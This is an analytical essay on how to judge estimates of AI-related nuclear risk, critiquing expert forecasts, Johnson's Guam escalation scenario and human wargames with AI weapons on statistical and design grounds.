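Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nuclear forecasters can't check this every day as weather forecasters can, and even decades without a catastrophe would barely help them choose between estimates. If a reader now finds the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% equally believable, and 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, the probability that the superforecasters' figure was the better one rises only from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. The ten years covered by Lugar's survey have already passed without a nuclear attack, but this is weak evidence against a 20% estimate, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

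A conditional forecast may never be tested, because its condition may not occur. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 US intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before they were encircled. The Carnegie Endowment cites the estimate as evidence that such numbers influence policy, since it apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

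Good forecasters can also disagree widely. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London during the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. At least one of those two estimates must have been badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the fact that no attack occurred that month.

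Superforecasters have earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolve within one to six months. Williams and colleagues tried to get earlier feedback by asking participants to predict the median expert's forecast, a technique called reciprocal scoring. Some research suggests that this can produce forecasts as accurate as those rewarded for matching real outcomes. But the score measures how well participants know what experts think, so it cannot expose a mistake that the experts share.

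### Estimates that involve AI

No expert elicitation appears to have estimated AI's total contribution to nuclear risk. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked forecasters about AI adoption. The median forecaster gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential component of its NC3 by 2028, and a 15% chance for China. These forecasts cover any such network, including one that removes noise from a signal.

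Those figures also include the condition that the public learns of the system by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adopting the technology and a 35% chance of that becoming known, which makes 21%. For China, the numbers were 70% and 15%, or about 10%. Reading the headline figures as adoption rates would therefore understate adoption and rank the United States above China, even though this forecaster thought China was more likely to adopt the technology. The figures also don't measure whether adoption would make nuclear use more likely.

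Williams and colleagues came closer to that question. One of the six general policies in their second questionnaire was an agreement among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to jointly assess the risks of AI in NC3 and suspend the use of high-risk models there. Participants estimated how much each policy would change the chance of a catastrophe. The estimate for this policy measures the effect of the agreement, not how much danger AI adds. A small effect might mean that AI in NC3 is fairly safe, or that the danger lies outside the agreement's scope, in conventional weapons or in India and Pakistan. The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, but the AI agreement is only one of them.

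The survey also touched on a fear central to RAND's workshops, that hidden forces can be found. Participants said how their forecast would change if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, and the median answer was no change. This counts against treating the detection of hidden forces as a major source of risk just because workshops keep raising it. It does not refute RAND's example, which concerned launchers on land, and the survey counted only wars with more than 10 million deaths. A sizeable minority could also have expected the risk to rise without changing the median.

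## Checking a written escalation scenario

A written scenario can expose steps that planners overlooked. It can also test a plan, for example by showing that it relies on a satellite the enemy would attack first. Writers also use scenarios to persuade. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note for HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, James Johnson combines theory with "plausible scenarios" to argue that military AI urgently needs new governance.

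Johnson is the political scientist who revived the idea of catalytic nuclear war. A reviewer in Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called his *AI and the Bomb* the most important book in recent years on preventing nuclear war. Johnson judges a scenario mainly by whether it changes how policymakers think and act, and less by whether it predicts the future, so a scenario could succeed even if nothing like it ever happened. The risk is that readers mistake a persuasive story for a likely one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that scenarios can be "highly misleading" as the main way of judging probability.

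### A false-flag attack that ends on Guam

Johnson's essay for the Modern War Institute contains three very short scenarios. In one, someone floods social media with false reports that a state is moving its mobile nuclear missiles, and its rival strikes first. In another, a state hires hackers to leak a deepfake video of a second state's commanders plotting to attack a third. The remaining one is a false-flag cyber operation, an attack disguised as someone else's work. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, tells the false-flag story at greater length and names the countries. For the story to reach its ending, all of these conditions must hold:

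1. The United States and China have begun fighting in the South China Sea.
2. A third party, perhaps a terrorist group with an apocalyptic world view, wants to set them against each other and can attack both countries' early-warning satellites.
3. The attack does enough damage to alarm both governments.
4. Neither can trace the attack, and each blames the other.
5. Each sees the attack as preparation for a first strike, and not as espionage or part of the fighting at sea.
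6. The United States raises its nuclear alert level and sends malware into the network that controls China's conventional forces.
7. The malware accidentally disables part of China's nuclear command network.
8. China's leaders think the damage was deliberate and fear that the United States is about to cut them off from their nuclear forces.
9. They delegate "pre-launch authority" to AI-powered decision-support systems.
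10. China fires tactical nuclear missiles at US bases on Guam.

Johnson assumes that the conflict occurs, that the two sides are unequal in military strength, and that the technology exists or is in development. He also assumes an intense security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defensive measures as preparations for an attack.

Some of the conditions are harder to meet than they first seem. The attacker hits both countries, so if Washington learned that China's satellites had also failed, it would have a reason to suspect someone else. The story works only if each government is unaware of the other's losses or dismisses them as a trick. Johnson also describes the American malware as a way to calm the crisis by signalling resolve. But a government that feared an imminent nuclear attack might well avoid tampering with its opponent's command network, and the scenario needs a reason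 why this one does not.

AI plays only a small part in the plot. It appears when China delegates authority, but Johnson attributes the launch to a lack of evidence about the attacker and to intense domestic political pressure. Such pressure acts on leaders, so they seem to be the ones who order the strike. If so, the story could end the same way without AI. If the AI system launches the missiles instead, the story needs a further condition, such as a false reading that the system classifies as an attack.

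Johnson uses his scenarios to support the hypothesis that new technology makes nuclear rivals more likely to use force in ways that could turn a crisis nuclear. In a companion scenario, China discovers American malware in its command network during a nuclear exercise and puts its nuclear forces on high alert. Johnson argues that these events could not happen without the new technology, and he counts that as support for his hypothesis. But the scenario shows only that this particular story needs the technology. Johnson chose how it ends, and other stories could reach the same point without the technology.

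A long plot is also a weakness by Johnson's own standards. He writes that a plausible scenario should have "a significant probability" of producing its outcome, and that an outcome becomes harder to predict as the chain of causes grows. But he declines to give any probabilities because he thinks statistical estimates are too crude for events like these. He presents the scenarios as illustrations meant to unsettle officials who are too confident that they can control a nuclear crisis. That aim is reasonable, but readers still need at least a rough probability to judge how much to worry.

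### Multiplying steps and adding routes

If the fighting has already begun, the remaining nine conditions can be grouped into five steps: the attack damages both countries' satellites; each government blames the other and fears a nuclear strike; American malware disables part of China's nuclear command network; China's leaders expect to be cut off and delegate authority to AI; and China launches. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

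A single unlikely step can reduce the chain's probability much further. Johnson acknowledges in his Modern War Institute essay that an attack on early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. If the satellite attack had only a 1% chance of happening and the other four steps each stayed at 70%, the chain's probability would be about 0.24%.

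Multiplication can also make a danger look too small. Nine conditions at 70% each give 4%, while the same story told in five steps gives 17%. The error is giving each part of a step the same probability as the whole step. If a step with a 70% chance is split into two equally likely parts, each part should have a chance of about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. Adding more sub-steps at 70% each could make any event look nearly impossible, even one that has already happened.

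Another way to underestimate the probability of a chain is to treat its steps as independent when they have a common cause. Imagine that leaders panic in half of all crises, and each of the five steps then has a 90% chance. In the other half they stay calm, and each step has a 50% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or about 31%, nearly double the 17% that comes from multiplying the averages. Conditional probabilities avoid this error because they give the chance of each step once the earlier ones have happened. In the Guam story, the common cause could be fear, since leaders who are frightened enough to blame their rival for the satellite attack are also more likely to see a malware accident as the start of a nuclear strike.

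Even a correct calculation gives the probability of only one story, and there may be many others. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use in a given crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Johnson makes a similar point when he concedes that each of his scenarios may look improbable by itself. Showing that the Guam story is far-fetched would be little evidence against the other dangers that Horowitz (2026) lists in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, such as AI-induced accidents.

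A common cause has the opposite effect on separate routes, because several then tend to occur in the same crises. If leaders panicked in one crisis in ten, and each of the ten routes had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use in those crises and no chance in others, each route would still have a 1% chance overall. But the chance of at least one leading to nuclear use would fall to about 6.5%. Johnson's three short scenarios overlap in this way, since they all depend on a government acting on a deception before anyone exposes it. Verifying evidence better during a crisis would make all three less likely, so they aren't three independent dangers.

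AI may also close some routes, for example by helping leaders manage escalation, as an article in War on the Rocks suggests.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding conditions to a story can never make it more probable. Every crisis in which a false-flag attack leads to a nuclear strike on Guam also includes a nuclear strike on Guam. People who rate the longer story as more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

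The psychologists found the same pattern in July 1982 among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

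Neither group of forecasters saw the other's question, so no individual gave contradictory estimates. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded people of a cause that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% may have been too low. If so, a scenario writer's story could correct a similar failure of imagination. But the two averages cannot both be right, and the experiment does not show which was further from the truth.

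The chance to win money did not remove the error. Students chose a sequence and could win $25 if it came up when the experimenters rolled a die with four green and two red faces. Of those who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely.

Part of the explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something as more common or probable when examples come to mind easily. In one minute, students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Imagining an event can have a similar effect. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or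 Gerald Ford winning. People who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than people who imagined Ford winning did.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested these effects on scenarios about AI and nuclear weapons. A simple test would ask one group to estimate the probability of a Chinese nuclear strike on a US base by 2035, and another to estimate the probability of a false-flag attack, a handover of authority to AI and then such a strike, all by 2035. A higher average in the second group would show that the extra details had made the strike seem more likely. Johnson knows that vivid detail can do this and wants to use it "to good effect", to make officials consider outcomes they would normally dismiss.

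Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the problem. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. The share fell to 25% when the question asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11% when students also estimated how many were over 55. An analyst could likewise ask experts to imagine 100 conflicts in the South China Sea and estimate how many would include each step of the scenario.

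### The decision that scenarios leave out

Nuclear war is common in scenarios, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Michaels (2024) argues in *Politically unthinkable* that this gap exists partly because many scenarios are about what to do after leaders have decided to use nuclear weapons, and so leave out the politics of that decision.

His main example is the Soviet first strike, which featured prominently in American debates of the 1970s and 1980s. In this scenario, Soviet missiles would destroy American land-based missiles, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, and Moscow would then threaten to destroy American cities unless Washington agreed to a ceasefire. Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, cited the scenario to justify an antiballistic missile system, and others used it to argue for a new land-based missile and against arms control measures.

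The debate over the scenario stayed mostly technical. Critics pointed out that fewer than 20% of the American nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union were on land-based missiles, so thousands would survive an attack on those missiles. The attack would immediately kill between 2 and 20 million Americans, and Soviet leaders could not be confident that a president would not retaliate. Supporters pointed to Soviet plans to evacuate cities, but an evacuation would take days and warn the United States of the attack.

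Michaels asks what the Soviet leaders would have wanted. The answers he found were vague or far-fetched. The physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1975 that Moscow might try to confine American influence to the English-speaking part of North America. A group of Harvard experts imagined a Soviet attack that killed 15 million Americans after a crisis over Berlin, but did not explain how the crisis would lead to the attack.

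He therefore proposes a political test with four parts. A scenario should show why nuclear weapons would achieve a political goal better than other means, and what extreme circumstances would make leaders abandon a long record of not using them. It should also identify who gives the order and when, and whoever gives the order should recognise how much the world would change afterwards.

The strategist Herman Kahn had already objected to this kind of reasoning. He asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible, though the war had happened. Michaels replies that policy analysis has to start from how governments have behaved, so a departure from that record needs an explanation. He adds that anyone who assumes an irrational enemy must also explain why a new weapon would deter it.

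The historical record is weaker evidence than Michaels suggests. He names 13 wars and crises with a nuclear dimension, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine. Even if they were independent and equally dangerous, 13 outcomes without nuclear use would be compatible with a risk of nuclear use of up to about 21% per case. Michaels says there were dozens of such cases, which would lower this upper limit.

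The test also depends on his premise that leaders would have to make a conscious decision to use nuclear weapons. The premise applies to the Guam scenario because, although neither government wants a nuclear war at the outset, China's leaders face that decision by the last step. It is unclear from the scenario what they would gain by attacking Guam. A limited strike there would leave the United States with its submarines and land-based missiles and a strong reason to retaliate. The scenario also needs a reason for China to break its longstanding pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

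The test is harder to apply to a false alarm. A leader who believes enemy missiles are already in the air may see a launch as retaliation, so a record of reluctance to strike first is weaker evidence of what that leader would do. Michaels concedes that fear of an American attack made more sense as a Soviet motive than the others strategists proposed. If leaders have delegated launch authority in advance, they made the political decision when they delegated it. The scenario then needs a plausible reason for them to give up that authority, perhaps months before the crisis.

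The test is almost no help in judging a scenario where a malfunction launches a weapon without an order from anyone. Such a launch involves no political goal, so whether the story is plausible depends on the locks, codes and software that would have to fail. Dismissing the scenario because no leader would want the resulting war would be a mistake.

### A checklist for the Guam scenario

The online essay *Burdensome Details* recommends watching for the word "and" in a forecast and lowering the estimate substantially each time it joins two details. Counting the conditions is a good place to start, but lowering the estimate by a fixed amount for each one would be arbitrary, because a detail that nearly always accompanies the rest barely reduces the probability.

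| Question | Answer for the Guam scenario |
|---|---|
| What is the starting point? | Fighting between the United States and China, so any estimate is per conflict, not per year |
| How many conditions must hold after that? | Nine, in five steps |
| Which step looks weakest? | A third party damages both countries' warning satellites without leaving a trace |
| Which steps have a common cause? | Mutual fear drives the misplaced blame, the reaction to the malware and the launch |
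| What does AI change? | Possibly nothing, if China's leaders order the strike themselves; AI could also make the satellite attack easier |
| Who decides to use nuclear weapons, and why? | Apparently China's leaders, for a gain the story does not explain |
| What could interrupt the chain? | Evidence that both countries were hit, or a conversation between the two governments that each believes |
| What other routes lead to nuclear use? | False reports of missile movements, deepfakes and machine errors, some of which overlap with this one |
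| What evidence would count against it? | Exercises in which teams that lose their satellites usually suspect a third party or wait for proof |

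## Reading human wargames that include AI or autonomous weapons

In a wargame, players decide how leaders react, whereas the writer of a scenario makes all those decisions alone. The ending of a wargame can therefore surprise its designers. But the designers still write the crisis, list the options and usually decide what the AI does. Before treating a game as evidence about AI, a reader has to separate the players' decisions from the designers'.

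### How a game is built

Crisis games of this kind developed in the Cold War, when American strategists wanted to study limited wars that might turn nuclear. Andrew Reddie, a wargaming researcher, outlined the format in lecture slides for ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament. A "Blue" team and a "Red" team took turns moving, and "Control" adjudicated, or ruled on, the results.

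A newer game from Stanford University has neither a Red team nor a Control group. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) prints the game's full script. The players begin with a slide briefing on a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats crowd a US aircraft carrier and its escorts and fire on an American helicopter. Each player takes a role, such as deputy secretary of defence or deputy secretary of state, and the team advises the president. The players read a list of available forces, discuss the crisis and write their aim and recommended actions on a form. The organisers then describe what happens next, and the team fills in another form.

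Many games end with a debrief, where players explain their choices. Their explanations can show, for example, that a team held its fire only because it had misread a rule. The Stanford team used questionnaires before and after the game, mainly to record the players' age, education and expertise.

These wargames usually don't include a working AI. In the Stanford game, players instead read a short description of a defence system that links the weapons of all the ships in the group, tells friend from foe and chooses targets. The system could fire on its own or wait for a person to approve each shot. According to the briefing, full autonomy would make it 25–30% more effective in combat.

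Other designers write the AI into the rules. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, changed the combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent self-driving and remotely operated fighting vehicles. If the self-driving vehicles win more battles under such rules, this is partly because of the numbers the designers chose. A combat game is also a poor guide to escalation. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing games about fighting to answer questions about deterrence, because political questions require very different information.

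### Machine speed in a RAND game

Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues studied AI in conventional crises in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report they called exploratory. It included a wargame with crewed and uncrewed forces. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

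The result most relevant to escalation is that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". Its significance depends on whether the escalation came from the players' decisions or from the rules of the game. Suppose a player set a ship to fire automatically without foreseeing how it would react to an enemy manoeuvre, and the ship fired before anyone could stop it. That would be a discovery about how people misjudge machines. But if the rules made autonomous systems always shoot first and prevented players from recalling them, the escalation would only reflect the designers' assumptions.

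RAND's summary doesn't include the rule on machine speed or how many times people played the game. Anyone citing the result as evidence that AI causes escalation needs both. A single game would be very weak evidence of how often escalation happens, because an outcome with a 5% chance still occurs in about one game in 20, and that game would look the same as one in which escalation was certain.

"Escalation" here also means escalation in a conventional conflict. A conclusion about nuclear use would require further steps that the game did not test.

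### What players knew about a rival's AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reports on two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. The CSIS researchers said that nobody had properly tested the warnings about AI and escalation. They described earlier wargames on the subject as illustrative, and designed theirs as a randomised experiment.

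The players advised an invented state, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple, over Green's ally, Orange. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and strike back. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, whose intelligence briefings differed in one part. One group was told how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other was told that Purple used AI, but not how widely or what part it played in Purple's decisions.

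Purple's moves were scripted, although the players did not know this. The game began with a dispute, and each player picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then bombed an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

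CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups on most measures. These included the mix and severity of their responses to the dispute, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, and how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

The exception came in the last round, when the group that knew less about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response. Its members argued that Green should escalate to de-escalate. CSIS suggests that this could be a new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a government responds more forcefully because it cannot tell how its rival's AI works. The idea is worth testing, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if none of the effects were real, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time.

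The rating scale for nuclear risk also makes the lack of a difference hard to interpret. On this scale, 1 meant "no risk", 2 a risk of limited conventional fighting, 4 a risk of a limited nuclear attack, and 6, the highest rating, a risk of a large nuclear attack on civilians. The ratings measure severity, not likelihood, so a player who saw a 2% chance of a limited nuclear attack and one who saw a 40% chance could both have answered 4.

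Players in both groups treated the crisis as a contest between human leaders and looked for ways to talk to the other side. Some worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but most thought the flights were worth the risk. From this, CSIS concludes that people will remain central to crisis management and that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own" (ML is machine learning).

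The experiment cannot support that last statement. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the comparison measures the effect of knowing about the AI, not of the AI itself. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival with no AI. People also made Green's choices and the organisers had written Purple's, so no algorithm could have made a decision, and humans would have been central whatever the players thought about AI. The discussions are still useful evidence of what experienced officials pay attention to, which here was mostly diplomacy.

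### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

The Stanford game was much larger, with 214 people from backgrounds in universities, intelligence, government or the armed forces, organised into 48 teams. Lamparth and colleagues reported on 107 experts in an earlier version of the paper, so readers may come across either number.

In the first move, each team recommended rules for using the AI defence system. The options ranged from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and shoot without asking. The organisers randomly varied two details in the description. Teams read that the system judged threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that the crew had either received only basic training or trained under high stress.

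In the second move, the president had authorised the system regardless of what the team had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, it opened fire on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The organisers then varied China's reaction. In one version, Xi Jinping secretly told officials that the time had come to take Taiwan, and China claimed control of the surrounding sea and airspace. In the other, China announced exercises but called for calm, and its boats moved away from the American ships.

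Lamparth and colleagues found that China's posture affected the teams' choices. They list "No Effect" for the system's accuracy and for the crew's training.

The 21 actions on the forms include cyber operations, economic punishment, a draft and "Invade/Attack", but no nuclear strike or nuclear alert. The forces available to the teams were Marines, fighter squadrons and ships. Players could describe their plans in their own words, but the comparisons between groups used the listed actions. The absence of nuclear attacks in 48 games is therefore not evidence of restraint. The rule that zero events in *n* trials limits the rate to about 3/*n* applies only if the event could have happened, as it could in the 580-player game on cyberattacks.

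Lamparth and colleagues' measure of aggressiveness could overstate how often human teams escalated. Among teams that made aggressive choices in the first move, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that began with de-escalatory choices. But every option in the second move except diplomacy and economic incentives counted as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter", so the 94% is not a rate of escalation. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare humans with language models.

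### Why "no detectable effect" is not "no effect"

If the groups were equal in size, 24 teams read about the more accurate system and 24 about the less accurate one. Suppose that half the teams in each group let the AI choose targets. The measured difference would be zero, with a 95% margin of error of

**1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/24 + 0.5 × 0.5/24) ≈ 0.28**

or 28 percentage points in either direction. A true difference of 20 points, such as 40% in one group and 60% in the other, would be important to anyone deciding whether to buy the system. A standard test with groups of this size would miss it about seven times out of ten. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the researchers would need about 190 teams in each group, or nearly eight times as many as they had.

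For CSIS, with 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, the margin would be wider still, at about 36 percentage points for a yes-or-no choice. Even that figure assumes that each player decided independently, but players discussed the crisis with the others in their room.

A weak treatment can also hide an effect. The Stanford teams learned about accuracy from one line in a long briefing, whereas China's posture changed the whole situation they were responding to. Players may have skipped the line or failed to work out what it implied. If the system assessed 300 incidents in three days, it would misjudge 3 to 15 of them at the higher accuracy and 45 to 90 at the lower. Players might have chosen differently if the briefing had given those numbers.

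As in the CSIS exercises, no group played without AI: every Stanford team had the AI weapon and had to deal with its misfire. The experiment could test whether a better AI weapon led to different advice, but not whether a crisis with an AI weapon is more dangerous than the same crisis without one. The second question is the one that matters for E₁ − E₀, the difference AI makes to the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use. A misfire by human gunners would have been a useful comparison, because Chinese leaders and American players might react to it much as they would to an AI misfire.

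### Newer games

Stanford's Hoover Institution has continued to run such games with players on both sides. The journalist Joshua Keating played a Chinese general in one in autumn 2025 and described it for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). The crisis closely resembles the one in the Stanford paper, seen from Beijing. His team of congressional staffers and China specialists let the navy switch on an AI defence system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests, but required a human order before it fired. A few days later the system malfunctioned and killed American service members anyway.

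If this version of the game worked like the earlier one, the malfunction would have happened whatever the team recommended, so it would not be evidence that human control fails. Keating acknowledges that his story comes from the game's script. The caution, however, came from the players. All the groups in his session kept a human in the loop, and they did not change their minds as the crisis grew worse.

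This is some evidence against the claim that leaders will hand control to machines under pressure, but it would be stronger with more groups. With five groups, for instance, the result would be compatible with a 45% chance that any given group would choose full autonomy. The players were also Americans in a Washington conference room, and Chinese generals might decide differently.

A few recent games do use working AI, but to answer other questions. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which an AI system played the opponent of defence attachés from NATO countries in an Arctic crisis. The system put realistic pressure on them through economic coercion and operations that were hard to trace. It was much worse at imitating the psychology of leaders and the volatile, personal decisions that Wolfe associates with Russia. Games with this kind of opponent might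 make crises look more orderly than they are.

NATO held another experiment in the same month to find out whether people and AI can work together in wargames, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Both projects help designers decide how to use AI in a game, but neither tests whether AI in weapons or warning systems makes nuclear war more likely.

### Telling a player's finding from a designer's assumption

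One way to tell whether a result came from the players or the designers is to imagine that the players had all done the opposite. The fishermen would still have died if every Stanford team had told the president to keep the AI switched off, so the misfire is a designer's assumption. If Keating's fellow players had chosen full autonomy, the report of the session would have been different, so their preference for human control is a finding about players. RAND's result on machine speed is hard to classify because the answer depends on a rule.

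A designer who wants to know how governments respond to an AI accident has to include one in the wargame. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a mistake to count the accident as a result. Lamparth and colleagues' script supports claims about what teams recommend after a misfire, but not about how often AI weapons misfire.

Assumptions can also make a game look safer. The president gave the Stanford teams three priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis with China. Green's instructions in the CSIS game were to deter Purple while limiting the risk of a wider war. Any caution the players showed may partly reflect these instructions. Changing the objective was enough to turn League and Dawson's language-model game nuclear. Human players might react less strongly to such a change, but telling them to defend Taiwan whatever the consequences could easily produce more violent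 recommendations.

The menu of options can also shape a wargame's results, because a team cannot choose an option that is missing and the spacing of the options affects what seems moderate. If a form lists five kinds of attack and one kind of diplomacy, a player who wants to appear balanced may choose an attack because it is in the middle of the list.

### How playing conditions affect the result

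A facilitator explains the rules, keeps the discussion moving and answers questions. Even a small remark can influence players, such as asking a quiet team whether it has considered a military response. In the CSIS exercises, each group met in its own room with a facilitator, so a difference between the groups could come from the facilitator or from one persuasive player. There were only four discussions in total, from two exercises with two rooms each. The Stanford design reduces this problem by using a fixed briefing and forms. Like the cyber game, it has no adjudicator.

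Players also tend to act rather than wait, a bias that would exaggerate escalation. They have set aside a day for a crisis, and a team that decides to wait has little to discuss. The CSIS rules strengthened this bias by requiring every player to give three responses in the first round, even those who thought Green should do nothing. In real crises, leaders can delay, and they often have domestic reasons to.

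In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) report a result that fits this concern. They ran an adapted version of the Stanford scenario at George Mason University with one team of people and one team run by the language model GPT-4. The human team was more aggressive. The bias towards action may explain this, but so could the personalities of the people on that one team.

The most serious mismatch is that players never have to decide within seconds whether to override a machine. In the Stanford briefing, the AI is needed because human crews cannot react fast enough to the threats around them. Yet the players discuss their recommendation around a table, with a planning horizon of seven days, and learn about the misfire only after it has happened.

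The slow discussion in the Stanford game imitates fairly well how governments decide in advance how much freedom to give a weapon, since they can take hours or weeks over that choice. It poorly imitates the decision facing an officer who sees the system lock on to an unidentified aircraft. The game therefore provides evidence about delegation, but hardly any about time compression.

### The case for exploratory games

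Defenders of small games point out that many were never meant to measure anything. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, separate games used for teaching from games used to answer a question. Researchers use some of the second kind to explore a new problem, and design others for repeated play so that they can draw inferences. An exploratory game can uncover a misunderstanding no one had thought of, and Panda and Reddie see value in games played only once or twice.

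League and Dawson accept that exploratory games are useful, but they criticise games that claim to be experiments. Most of those they reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly calculate statistical significance. They attribute this partly to a lack of money and players. Experienced officials are hard to recruit even for one afternoon, and a precise answer would need hundreds of sessions.

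A single game is enough to suggest the hypothesis that machine speed could cause inadvertent escalation, and RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. CSIS could likewise have suggested that AI might matter less than people fear. Instead, it stated that AI poses no risks on its own, which is too strong to defend as a hypothesis, as the claim that AI causes wars would be.

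Researchers could test RAND's hypothesis by repeating the game with the same autonomous ships and changing only how long players have to cancel an attack. If teams with five seconds escalated no more often than teams with five minutes, and there were enough teams to detect a difference, speed would look much less dangerous.

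## Explaining why human players so rarely use nuclear weapons

Most people who play a frightened government in a wargame refuse to use nuclear weapons first, although several theories predict that such a government will be tempted to. In the 580-player game on cyberattacks, 91% of teams did not use their nuclear weapons, even though the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Players in other games have used them far more often. Warnings about AI draw on the same theories, so it matters whether the players' restraint is evidence against the theories or a result of how the games were designed.

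### What the theories predict

One theory concerns pre-emption, or striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. A recent version is the worry that AI could find hidden missiles. Schneider and colleagues quote Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, who warned in 1987 that the superpowers might fear so much for their command systems that they would "take seriously the need to strike first".

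Another theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who looked for a way to make a suicidal threat believable. His solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deliberately raises the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, describe his image of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can dance on the loose gravel, at the risk that one of them slips, until the other gives in.

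In the same collection, Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott object that even after an accident someone has to decide how to respond, though emotion can make that decision unpredictable. Joshua Rovner suggests that threats of this kind may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. If Pauly and McDermott are right, evidence about how people decide is useful even for some crises that begin with a malfunction.

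Another theory is that new technology makes leaders afraid because they cannot tell how well it works or what a rival intends to do with it. Schneider and colleagues compared this theory with two other hypotheses. Uncertainty might make leaders more careful, or the real danger might be misplaced certainty, which leads them to overrate a new weapon and attack too boldly. They used the cyber game to try to distinguish among the three.

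### What officials said in Cold War games

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) draws on the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior officials faced both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. The records include long discussions after play in which participants explained their choices. Some participants also advised presidents in real crises. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are".

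Pauly looked for five reasons for not using nuclear weapons. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) lists how many games contained each one. Fear of retaliation appeared in 12 games, the view that nuclear weapons would serve no military purpose in nine, and concern about reputation in eight. Only one record mentioned the danger of setting a precedent. The review gives both two and three as the number that mentioned ethics.

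These counts of arguments do not give a rate of nuclear use. Even if the officials had not used nuclear weapons in any of the 26 games, the true rate could still be as high as about 11% under the 3/*n* rule.

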